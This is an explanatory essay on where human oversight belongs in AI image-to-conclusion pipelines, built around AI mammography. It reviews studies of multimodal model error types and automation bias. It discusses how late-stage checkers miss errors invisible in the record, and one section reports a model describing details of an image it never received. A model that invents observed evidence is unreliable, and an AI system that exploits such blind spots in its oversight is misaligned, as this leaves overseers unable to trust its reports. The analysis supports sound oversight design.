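# Which stage of a perception-to-reasoning pipeline should humans oversee?

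## What are the stages, and what can a person check at each?

A perception-to-reasoning pipeline is an AI system that takes in a signal such as an image, turns it into some form of description, and reasons from that description to a conclusion. Such systems analyse medical scans, satellite pictures and vehicle camera feeds. Where mistakes could do harm, the organisations that run these systems usually want a person to check the work. That person has limited time, so someone has to decide whether to spend it on the signal, the description or the conclusion.

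Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when a risk calls for it. An intervention can be as small as correcting one output or as large as redesigning the system. Some oversight is slow and aggregate, as when developers watch a model's accuracy drift over months. Where people look matters most for real-time oversight, and the paper gives the example of a radiologist correcting errors in an AI-generated report on one patient. According to the paper, whether the radiologist finds an error depends on how detectable it is, how able the radiologist is to identify it, and how well the available interventions work. All three change with the checkpoint, the place in the pipeline where the person looks and can correct or stop the system.

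### A mammogram, from image to recommendation

A screening mammogram, an X-ray exam of the breasts, normally consists of four images, one of each breast from above and one of each at an angle from the side. An AI system could read these images, mark regions that might matter, describe them, assign a BI-RADS category and recommend either a biopsy or a return to routine screening.

The American College of Radiology (ACR) maintains BI-RADS, the standard scale and vocabulary for breast imaging. ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) links each category to an action. Categories 1 (negative) and 2 (benign) lead to routine screening, and category 3 (probably benign) leads to closer follow-up, typically after six months. Categories 4 (suspicious) and 5 (highly suggestive of malignancy) lead to a tissue diagnosis, usually by biopsy. Category 0 means the assessment is incomplete because the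 radiologist needs more images, or earlier ones for comparison.

*MammoSeek* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system with nearly this structure. A multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text, receives the four views and writes an impression of each breast. It can then call a detector, a separate image model, for a list of candidate regions. Most of these are false alarms, and the language model selects which to magnify. It then reports its findings in BI-RADS terms, gives each breast a category and adds a recommendation.

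The simplified example combines two appointments into one. MammoSeek follows the convention that a screening exam gets only category 0, 1 or 2, while categories 3 to 5 are for the diagnostic work-up after a recall. A system that goes straight from a screening image to "biopsy" skips the recall, but the order of the stages is the same either way. Radiologists also write in this order. The report layout from ACR (2025) has the findings, then the assessment, then the management recommendation.

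The raw input is the four images plus the data attached to them, such as the woman's name and which breast each image shows. The intermediate representation is whatever the system produces on the way to its conclusion, such as marked regions, magnified crops and descriptive terms. The conclusion is the category and the recommendation.

| Checkpoint | What the person sees | What the person asks | What the person can change |
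|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | The four images, their labels, any earlier mammograms | Are these her images? Are they complete and sharp? What do they show? | Replace a wrong file, order a repeat image, fetch earlier ones, record a reading |
| Intermediate representation | Marks laid over the image, with terms such as "mass, irregular, spiculated" | Does each mark sit on something real? Is anything unmarked? Do the terms fit? | Add, move or delete a mark, replace a term, rerun the last stage if the software allows it |
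| Conclusion | A category and a recommendation for each breast | Is this the right category and the right next step for her? | Accept, override, or pass the case to another reader |

Some images cannot support any conclusion, and category 0 exists partly for these cases. Dense breast tissue can hide small masses, and a person who sees only "category 1" cannot tell that the image was poorly suited to finding them. The "raw" image a person checks may also differ from the one the model received. The radiologist's monitor shows the image at full resolution, but many multimodal models receive a shrunken copy in which, as Ding and colleagues point out, calcium specks under a millimetre across disappear.

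At the middle stage, a fixed vocabulary makes descriptions much easier to check. Under the ACR definitions, a mass has a circumscribed margin if at least 75% of its edge is sharply demarcated, and a spiculated margin if lines radiate from it. Anyone with the image open can check whether those terms fit. A caption such as "somewhat concerning area" gives them much less to check.

The conclusion is the quickest stage to read but the least detailed. Category 4 covers likelihoods of cancer from 2% to just under 95%, so an error that raised a lesion's estimated likelihood from 10% to 60% would change its subcategory but not the recommended biopsy. The conclusion also combines an assessment ("suspicious") with a recommendation ("biopsy"), which the four-stage model of automation in human-factors research separates.

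### Modular systems and single models

How much a person can do at the middle stage depends on how engineers built the system. In a modular system, the middle stage produces a separate output that the last stage uses. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) describes a mammography model that starts from a region around a mass, predicts the type of margin, and computes the likelihood of malignancy from the margin scores. To predict the margin, the model compares patches of the image with stored examples of each type, and it shows the radiologist which patch resembled which example. Barnett and colleagues intended the radiologist to check whether these comparisons are plausible and overrule them where necessary. Concept bottleneck models apply the same idea to a list of named features.

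A modular system computes named features $c = f(x)$ from an image $x$, then computes a conclusion $y = g(c)$ from those features. In theory, the image influences the conclusion only through $c$, so a person who corrects $c$ changes the input to the last stage.

A single multimodal model has no such handoff between stages. *From Perception to Reasoning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual architecture, in which an encoder turns the image into numbers, a fusion module aligns those numbers with text, and a language model generates the answer. The middle stage consists of activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs. In the mammography model from *Mammo-FM* (Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), the encoder turns one view into a grid of 48 by 29 patches with 2,048 numbers for each patch, or nearly three million numbers in total. For report writing, four such encoders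 feed a language model.

Nobody can proofread the activations, but Ghosh and colleagues train a second network that breaks them into 16,384 units, some of which respond to recognisable patterns such as masses. To link a unit to a sentence in the radiologist's report, they switch the unit off and find the sentence whose match with the image drops most. This is a way to study the model, but its output is far from something a radiologist could correct between patients.

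A user can also put the whole question to a general-purpose model. *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (2026) tests ChatGPT-5.2 and three others, asking each for a BI-RADS category and a biopsy decision from the images. Such a model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. *MammoExpert* (Dai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for training models to do this, which nine senior radiologists annotated in three phases: what is visible, what its features are, and what diagnosis follows.

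On the screen the result looks much like the output of a modular system. Zhu and colleagues even write the chain of thought as if it were one. For a single written step $r$, their formula comes down to:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid r)$$

The sum is over everything the model might write at that step, and in the formula the answer $y$ depends on the input $x$ only through $r$. In a longer chain, each step depends on the input and the previous step, and the answer depends only on the last step. But a multimodal language model normally still has the image's activations available when it generates the answer, so the formula need not hold. The written steps may reflect what produced the answer, or they may only be a plausible story. Faithfulness is the degree to which the steps match what produced the answer.

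MammoSeek falls between the two designs. Its language model writes the findings, but a separate statistical formula determines whether to recall the woman. That formula uses three scores from image models and the language model's BI-RADS category, but not the wording of the findings. If the formula flags a breast for recall in which the language model found nothing, the software adds the highest-scoring candidate region to the report. So a radiologist who changed "spiculated" to "circumscribed" in the finished report would improve the description without changing the recall decision.

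### Reviewing an output and judging the evidence

"Human review" can mean looking at the machine's output and deciding whether to accept it, or forming an independent judgment from the same evidence before seeing that output, then comparing the two. A radiologist who sees the system's answer, "left breast, category 2", glances at the image and agrees has reviewed the output. One who reads the four images and writes down "left breast, category 0" before opening the system's output has made an independent reading. Both looked at the image, so a log of who opened which file would not be enough to tell the two apart.

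The distinction also applies later in the pipeline. In the middle, a reviewer decides whether the label "spiculated" is acceptable, while an independent judge sees the marked region without the label and picks a margin term. At the end, a person might assign a category from the system's findings without seeing the category the system chose. That person's judgment is independent of the system's reasoning but not of its perception, so it would not account for any mass the system missed.

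Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, similarly distinguishes clinicians who form hypotheses before they consult a system, and then treat its output as one piece of evidence, from clinicians whose judgement starts from the output. Sánchez describes these as the two ends of a continuum. Real practice probably often falls between them, since a radiologist may form a partial impression before the system's marks appear.

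Reviewing leaves more room for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and neglect evidence against it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes this as the clinician accepting the system's guidance and no longer looking for confirmation. *Michael is better than Mehmet* gives a definition from Mosier and colleagues that divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where the person follows a wrong suggestion. A radiologist commits an omission error by passing over a visible mass because the system left it unmarked, and a commission error by recalling a healthy woman because the system marked a harmless overlap of tissue.

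### Early checks and late checks

Suppose a woman has a small spiculated mass in her left breast and the system recommends routine screening. A clerk may have attached another woman's images to her record. The system may have had the right images but failed to mark the mass. Or it may have marked the mass and described it correctly but still assigned category 2.

A person who inspects the raw input can find the swapped file, but not the missing mark or the wrong category, because those errors have not happened yet. Even a perfect independent reading of the image exposes the machine's omission only when someone later compares the two readings. A person who checks the middle stage can find the missing mark and might notice the swap, but the wrong category has not yet been assigned. Only a check on the conclusion comes after every error could have occurred, so in principle it can catch them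 all.

The person at the end has to recognise each error from its result, but here every error produces the same recommendation. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for systems that may drift from their goals. If two runs leave identical records and only one has gone wrong, a checker who reads only the record cannot judge both correctly, and adding checkers who read the same record does not help. The paper's example is a bibliography entry, which looks the same whether or not the cited work exists.

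The proof is nearly trivial, since the same evidence leads to the same verdict, but it applies directly to the mammogram. A report would say "no suspicious finding" for both a healthy breast and a missed mass, so a second radiologist who reads only that sentence can't tell them apart. A wrong category is easier to catch, because "spiculated mass" contradicts "category 2", and a person who sees both can notice this without opening the image. That person would need the image to catch the missed mass and the woman's identity data to catch the swapped file. A late check can therefore catch early errors only if it includes the early evidence, and then it takes about as much work as the early check would have.

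### Measuring a check

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a system or reader correctly flags. If 10 women in a group of 1,000 have cancer and the system recalls 8 of them, its sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases correctly cleared. If the system sends 891 of the other 990 women back to routine screening, its specificity is 90%.

Catch rate instead measures the share of errors at a checkpoint that the person there detects. The system above made 101 errors: 2 missed cancers and 99 needless recalls. A radiologist who spots 1 of the missed cancers and 50 of the needless recalls has a catch rate of 51 in 101, about half. This measure counts a missed cancer and a needless recall equally, though few patients would. It also ignores false alarms, so a radiologist who rejected every output would have a perfect catch rate.

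Catch rates at different checkpoints aren't directly comparable, because each is calculated from a different number of errors. As a made-up example, suppose a pipeline has 100 errors, 10 of which are already in the input. A person who checks the raw input and catches 9 of those 10 has a catch rate of 90%, but 91 errors remain. A person who checks the conclusion and catches 40 of the 100 has a catch rate of only 40% but removes far more errors.

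These measures assume that someone can eventually tell which outputs were wrong. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) define it as how to make good use of scarce human oversight in training AI models, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) define it as how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. A screening service with more mammograms than its radiologists have time to read has a problem much like the first. It would have the second if its system found signs of cancer in tissue that looked normal to every radiologist. Radiologists could not then tell true findings from false ones by careful review or independent reading, and the service would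 have to wait for a biopsy or later scans.

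## At which stage do multimodal systems make their mistakes?

Checking one stage is worthwhile only if enough errors happen at that stage or before it. Researchers can rarely tell from a wrong answer alone which stage caused it, so they use four methods to find out. They ask the model about the image separately, replace the image with a correct description, remove the image, or read the wrong answers and label each with a likely cause.

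### Testing perception and reasoning separately

Suppose a diagram shows a triangle BDF with 65° marked at F and 40° at B, and the question asks for the angle at D. The correct answer is 75°, but a model answers 85°. It may have misread 65° as 55° and subtracted correctly, or read both angles correctly and made a mistake in the subtraction.

A researcher can separate perception errors from reasoning errors by first asking the model only what the angle at F measures. The researcher then removes the diagram, writes "in triangle BDF, angle F is 65° and angle B is 40°", and asks the original question again. The model has a perception problem if it gets the angle at F wrong but solves the written version, and a reasoning problem if it reads the angle correctly but fails the written version.

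*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces MATHLENS, a benchmark of 926 geometry problems. Each problem starts as a formal list of facts. Software uses this list to draw the diagram, write an equivalent text, and generate about seven two-choice questions on what the diagram shows. The questions cover every fact the formal solution needs.

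With its reasoning mode on, Claude 4 Sonnet failed 35.6% of the problems when they were presented as diagrams and 15.9% when they were presented as text. Even if it failed all of the latter in both forms, it solved more than half of the problems it had failed as diagrams when it was given the facts in words. The same calculation gives at least a third for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three are 2025 models, and the proportions may be different for newer ones.

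Some errors belong to neither perception nor reasoning. A model may read the 65° correctly when asked, solve the written version of the problem, and still answer 85° when it has to do both at once. Chung and colleagues call these errors multimodal-specific. In the models they studied, reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) reduced both perception and reasoning errors, and multimodal-specific errors made up a growing share of those that remained. Some of these may still involve low-level visual problems, such as failing to find the right lines in the diagram.

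A strictly modular system should not make such errors, because its last stage uses only the features the middle stage outputs. In a single multimodal model, doing well on each part doesn't guarantee doing well on the whole, so an organisation that tests only the parts would overestimate the system.

Perception and reasoning also affect each other. Chung and colleagues found that training on text alone improved some models' answers about diagrams, apparently in part because the models learned to reconsider their first reading.

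### Sorting wrong answers by cause

Most real images don't come with a formal list of facts, so researchers usually label failed answers instead. The largest such exercise is in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which tests 25 models on 522 questions about images and videos. Each question requires an inference that people make from everyday experience, such as whether the T in a "WAL-MART" sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down. People answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly.

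Guo and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Astra without the images and videos, and its score fell to 6.6%. The drop shows that the model needed them, but not what went wrong in the questions it failed when it had them. The test also showed that a detailed description is weak evidence that a model has seen anything. When asked what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, the model correctly answered that a flood had, and cited exposed roots and uprooted trees in a picture it had never received.

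To find the causes, Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 of the models into three families:

- Perception (53%): the model misread something the scene shows, such as which way a person faces or whether an object would fit in a gap.
- Latent inference (41%): the model missed or misread something the scene only implies, such as a person's intention or a hidden quantity.
- Reasoning (5%): the model had the facts right and drew the wrong conclusion.

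In the remaining cases, under 1%, the model gave no definite answer. GPT-6 Astra answered that the T would hit the stop sign because the two were vertically aligned. This looks like a perception error in which the model treated overlap in the flat picture as alignment in space.

Claude Opus 5, which was also one of the models under test, assigned all these labels. It received the question, the human-written reference answer and the failed answer, but apparently not the image. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 40 tokens, about a sentence or two, so the labeller often had little text from which to identify the error. *MMErroR* (2026) tests how well models can identify the type of error in a chain of reasoning.

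The boundary between the families is also debatable. The most common single cause, at 21%, is that the model missed the decisive cue, which Guo and colleagues count as latent inference. Counting overlooked visual cues as perception failures instead would put perception at about 74%.

The choice of questions also affects the split. Reviewers rejected any question that a sharp close-up of the right spot would answer, because they wanted to test inference rather than perception. They also excluded questions that need calculation or specialist knowledge. Of the 3,466 questions annotators wrote, 522 remained. Every remaining question requires an inference about something not shown, which raises the 41%, and few involve a long deduction, which lowers the 5%. The 53% is surprisingly high because the benchmark leaves out pure perception tasks. But the 5% is not evidence that reasoning errors are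 rare in systems that do harder reasoning.

The stage at which most failures occur also differs between still images and video. Perception accounts for 66% of failures on still images, while latent inference accounts for 57% of failures on video, where a model has more opportunities to miss something.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) kept the simple perception tasks. Their benchmark has 544 prompts that are easy for people, and 316 of them include an image. One asks how many mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Across 18 models and 5,552 wrong answers, visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%).

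Here too a model did the labelling, but this one, Claude Fable 5.2, was given the image. A second labeller, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed nearly the same share of mistakes to perception. The 73% is approximate because the researchers spot-checked the labels without systematic human validation, and both models could make the same labelling errors.

Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Kelly and colleagues grouped the prompts into families of four close variants and estimated how often a model would get all four right on four tries each. When they raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort, this score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

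Extra reasoning removes many of the other errors and leaves the visual ones, which partly explains why perception's share is so large. That share can be large even when a model makes few errors. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the prompts correctly on a single try, so even if all of its errors were perceptual, a person checking its work would find only about two in every hundred answers.

### When the misreading happens

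An earlier study found a similar share of perception errors. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to label the wrong answers of Vision-R1, a small model trained to reason about images. They found 55% perception errors and 33% logical errors, leaving about 12% for gaps in knowledge.

They then interrupted the model at commas, full stops and line breaks in its reasoning and made it answer immediately. If any of these early answers was right, they counted the error as recoverable. Tian and colleagues report the recoverable portion of perception errors as 32.35%. This wording suggests a share of perception errors, but they also write that most perception errors were recoverable, which fits only if 32.35% is a share of all errors. The measure is generous, as they acknowledge, because a model with many chances to answer will sometimes be right by luck.

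Their explanation is that the model attends less and less to the image as it writes. When they showed it the image again at intervals, accuracy rose by about 1.5% over ordinary reasoning. If this is right, perception errors can also happen later in the response. A model could describe a chart correctly in its second sentence and incorrectly in its twentieth, and a person who checked only the opening description would miss the error.

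### Medical images

The medical evidence is thinner and less consistent. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), radiologists, trainees and five AI models each diagnosed 50 deliberately difficult cases from a single image. The radiologists scored 83%, the trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. More reasoning barely helped here either. GPT-5 scored 25% at low effort and 26% at high effort, while its average response time rose from about 10 seconds to 66.

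Datta and colleagues describe perceptual errors, especially missed findings, as prevalent but give no percentages. Their examples show how different the errors can be. In one, GPT-5 missed a ureterocele, a swelling where the tube from the kidney enters the bladder, and reported multiple cysts in normal kidneys. In another, it listed signs of over-inflated lungs but then called the chest X-ray normal.

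Two other studies counted errors by type, with opposite results. For *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026), two medical experts checked 202 reasoning steps from 50 cases and found errors in 44 steps, of which 77% were misread images. In the same study, models were substantially more accurate when given an expert's written description of the images. For *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025), two neurologists labelled 100 wrong answers about brain and nerve cases. They attributed 51% to reasoning, 27% to misread images, 13% to invented findings and 9% to missing knowledge. Reasoning errors still outnumber perception errors if invented findings are counted as perception errors.

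| Study | What the labels cover | Who labelled | Perception | Reasoning or logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 8,573 failed attempts on everyday scenes | Claude Opus 5 | 53% | 5% |
| Kelly and colleagues | 5,552 wrong answers on easy tasks, some text-only | Claude Fable 5.2 | 73% | no single figure |
| Tian and colleagues | Wrong answers on visual and mathematical benchmarks | GPT-5 | 55% | 33% |
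| *Medical thinking with multiple images* | 44 faulty reasoning steps | Two medical experts | 77% | most of the rest |
| *Beyond Classification Accuracy* | 100 wrong answers in neurology | Two neurologists | 27%, or 40% with invented findings | 51% |

Part of the disagreement may come from what the experts counted, since a model can make a faulty step and still answer correctly, or make several faulty steps in one wrong answer. The tasks also differ. *Beyond Medical Diagnostics* (2026) asks spatial questions about scans, and its human annotators found mostly errors with numbers and with relations such as position and size. *Med-CMR* (2025) sorted 100 errors by hand and found that image recognition, reasoning and missing medical knowledge were all major causes.

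Chung and colleagues are sceptical of hand-labelled error breakdowns in general. The categories vary between benchmarks, annotators disagree, and most analyses cover a single model that soon goes out of date. A more fundamental problem is that annotators infer the cause of an error from what the model wrote, which may not be what produced the answer. Swapping in a correct description is a better test because it changes the input and measures the result.

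*Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) describes a misdiagnosis that no check of the model's image reading would have fixed. The model diagnosed cancer, as early scans and cell samples suggested, but the patient had a lung inflammation related to smoking. The model overlooked that the lesion had later shrunk and that a biopsy pointed to a different diagnosis.

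### Do perceptual errors call for a perception check?

Most errors on everyday images are probably perceptual, while for medical images it depends on the task. Even where most errors are perceptual, this justifies having a person check perception only if the person sees better than the model on that task and the organisation can afford the check.

Suppose a person answers every question from the image and that answer always replaces the model's. If the model's accuracy is $m$ and the person's is $h$, the change in accuracy is

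$$(1-m)\,h_{\text{wrong}} - m\,(1-h_{\text{right}}) = h - m,$$

where $h_{\text{wrong}}$ and $h_{\text{right}}$ are the person's accuracy on the questions the model got wrong and right. The first term is the errors the person fixes and the second is the errors the person introduces. The share of errors that are perceptual doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.

The gain over GPT-6 Astra would be almost 40 points on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, but there would probably be a loss on *Humanity's First Exam*. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, whereas individual people got 90.8% on the one prompt they saw from each family. Kelly and colleagues had already removed the prompts that fewer than three of four people solved, so this figure overstates people's accuracy. If a model is right 97% of the time, a person is right 91% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the person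 would fix about three answers in every hundred and introduce about nine errors.

The person could still help if someone rechecked the dozen or so answers on which the person and the model disagree. People and models tend to fail on different tasks. In Kelly and colleagues' data, people were most accurate on vision prompts and least accurate on mathematical ones, while the reverse was true of the models. Across 19 kinds of task, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. Disagreement is therefore informative, and the pattern is a reason to give people the visual questions rather than a random sample.

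People are much better than models at some visual tasks. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin et al., 2026) contains 2,876 questions that three annotators all answered correctly. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of them with three tries at each, and only 27.5% of the counting questions. The selection favours people, because the researchers kept only questions that people get right and dropped those that were easy for models. The results still identify tasks, especially counting, where an ordinary person can correct a leading model.

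In radiology, how much human oversight helps depends on who does it. On the 50 hard cases, a trainee would have been more accurate than the 2025 models but still wrong more than half the time. Newer models may have narrowed or closed the gap with trainees.

People took a median of one minute per vision prompt in *Humanity's First Exam*, where each prompt asks one thing about one image. At that rate, a thousand images would take almost 17 hours. A real description contains many claims, and Chung and colleagues found about seven facts to ask about even in a textbook triangle.

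The effort of checking also depends on the kind of perceptual error. When GPT-5 reported cysts in normal kidneys, a radiologist could have looked at the kidneys and seen none. But the output didn't mention the missed ureterocele, so a radiologist would have had to search the whole image, which is close to reading it from scratch. Checking a system's description against the image therefore takes much less effort for false claims than for omissions, and omissions are common.

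Software can fix some of these errors without a person. Guo and colleagues gave four models tools to crop, zoom and look again, and their combined failures on the same questions fell from 944 to 759. Errors like the one with the falling T only fell from 102 to 101, because zooming into a flat picture doesn't recover depth. With the tools, Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8% to 51.3% but took a median of 72 steps per question.

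Some reasoning errors, by contrast, take almost no time to catch because the findings contradict the conclusion, as when GPT-5 called the chest X-ray normal. A service with little radiologist time might catch more errors per hour by looking for such contradictions, even if most of its system's errors were perceptual.

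## How often do people catch a wrong conclusion?

In most research on people working with AI, the person is at the end of the pipeline. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Researchers test how well this check works by giving experts wrong outputs and counting how many the experts correct.

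### Wrong BI-RADS categories

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign a BI-RADS category to each of 50 mammograms. Every mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions, used for training, were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. On the 12 wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high.

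The radiologists may have noticed more errors than this, because a radiologist who rejected the suggestion but picked another wrong category still counts as wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes a Milan experiment in which readers followed deliberately wrong advice in only about a third of cases.

The radiologists never rated the 12 mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many they would have got wrong anyway. That number can be large. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of consultations, compared with 40.4% for physicians who could not see it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Cases that are hard for the system are often hard for people too, so part of what looks like automation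 bias is the two making the same mistake independently. That probably explains little of the mammography result, where a fall from 80% to 20% seems too large to come from harder cases alone.

### Missed cancers and false alarms

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, University of Nottingham, 2026) compared how ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme read mammograms with and without a commercial AI system. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, first read 60 mammograms unaided while cameras tracked their eyes. At least six weeks later, they read the same cases with the AI, which marked suspicious regions and scored each from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors. The system missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in another 14.

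With AI, the readers' median sensitivity on the missed cancers fell from 71% to 39%, or from 10 of the 14 cancers detected to between 5 and 6. Their median specificity on the false alarms rose from 21% to 39%, or from 3 of the 14 healthy women correctly cleared to between 5 and 6.

When readers could see the AI's output, they caught the same share of its missed cancers as of its false alarms. But when the AI missed a cancer, they overlooked cancers they had found when reading alone, while its false alarms did no harm compared with reading alone and may even have helped.

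On the missed cancers, the readers' gaze also settled less often, at 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib's explanation that readers searched less when the AI had not highlighted the right area. But the difference is less than one pause of the gaze in a 25-second reading, which seems small compared with a loss of four or five cancers in 14. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

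The reason specificity rose is less clear. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious without AI. With AI, only two did, although the system displayed three marks. Taib and colleagues conclude that readers may dismiss false alarms. However, the marks scored only 35, 35 and 10, and readers could reasonably have found such low scores reassuring. Both changes also amount to fewer recalls. Every reader used the AI in the second round, so a general reluctance to recall in that round would have produced the same pattern.

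If the asymmetry is real, it limits what a final check can do. To find a cancer the AI missed, the reviewer has to search the whole image again, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. Nearly all women who attend screening are healthy, so a service would have to repeat that search on a great many normal mammograms to catch a few misses.

A vendor can reduce misses by lowering the score at which the system flags an examination, but this adds false alarms. Taib and colleagues advise vendors to minimise misses without showing more marks, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 with four or more, but these aims conflict. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, pooled screening studies of Transpara, a commercial system that scores examinations from 1 to 10. At a threshold of 9, it wrongly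 flagged 10.8% of examinations and missed a cancer in 0.12%. At a threshold of 3, it wrongly flagged 71.8% and missed a cancer in 0.02%. In 10,000 examinations, the lower threshold would avoid about 10 misses and add about 6,100 false alarms.

### When readers believe a false alarm

Less experienced radiologists handle false alarms worse. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in brain arteries) on 20 scans. A commercial AI system had produced at least one false alarm on half of the scans. Each radiologist read every scan once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. When using the AI, they had to look at its marks before the original images.

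Without AI, the three trainees were certain there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked spots in 19 of 30 ratings. With AI, they were certain in only 7 of 30, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. The three specialists were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without AI.

Reviewers who notice an error don't always correct it. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing AI ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors but rarely changed their own ratings.

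The aneurysm software also had clear benefits. The trainees' sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, and average reading time for all nine radiologists fell from 179 to 136 seconds. The trainees' specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but this change could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm. Many of the radiologists assumed that the vendor had tuned the software for high sensitivity and worried little about misses, which is concerning given the Nottingham results.

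Other studies don't show the same asymmetry. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the AI in 70% of its misses and in 70% to 76% of its false alarms (the paper's figures for false alarms are slightly inconsistent). *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 occasions on which at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right 76 times, and 52 of those were fractures the AI had missed. These results show that experts can find what a system has overlooked, but they don't give a catch rate because they leave out every AI error that most of the radiologists accepted.

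### Errors in drafted text

Some systems write a draft report instead of marking an image. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot with one radiologist, two trainees and 20 chest CT scans. The readers started some reports from the usual template, which describes a normal scan, and others from a simulated AI draft. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the scans' original radiology reports and, in half the cases, introduced one to three errors, such as invented or omitted findings.

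Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft, although one of the three readers was slower on average with drafts. The finished reports averaged 0.38 clinically significant errors with the template and 0.27 with the draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The pilot is encouraging about time but provides little evidence about errors. The averages correspond to about 11 errors in 29 reports and 8 in 30, so the pilot could have detected only a very large effect. Acosta and colleagues counted the errors left in the final reports without separating planted errors from the readers' own, so we can't calculate how often readers caught the planted ones. Apart from the planted errors, the drafts were probably better than a real system's, because they came from radiologists' reports. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft,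 true or false, which helps a reader check an invented finding but not notice a missing one. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a radiology AI company, including one who had co-founded it.

In experiments that plant errors and count how many are caught, people catch fewer than the pilot might suggest. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) discusses one by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the errors. They caught omissions about as often as factual errors. By contrast, the eight AI reviewer designs that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes detected added or altered facts fairly well but did little better than chance on omissions.

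| Study | The machine's errors | Share that people rejected or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong BI-RADS categories | 20% to 46%, rising with experience |
| Taib and colleagues | Missed cancers and false alarms on mammograms | 39% of each |
| *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* | Misses and false alarms on ultrasound images | 30% of misses, 24% to 30% of false alarms |
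| *EduPanel* | Planted errors in ratings of teaching videos | 40% of misses, 51% of false alarms |
| Biro and colleagues, in Fox and colleagues | Planted errors in drafted messages | About 25% to 33% |

In nearly every row, people let more than half of the errors through, though the tasks and measures differ too much to average meaningfully. Some errors are much easier to catch. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed this, and the least experienced one left it in.

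### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

People can miss most of a system's errors and still do better with it than without it. The fetal ultrasound readers followed most of the AI's errors, but they still separated normal from abnormal findings better with its help. Their area under the curve, which measures this ability, rose from 68.9% to 90.0%. The AI was right in 88% of cases, and the readers gained more from those cases than they lost on the rest.

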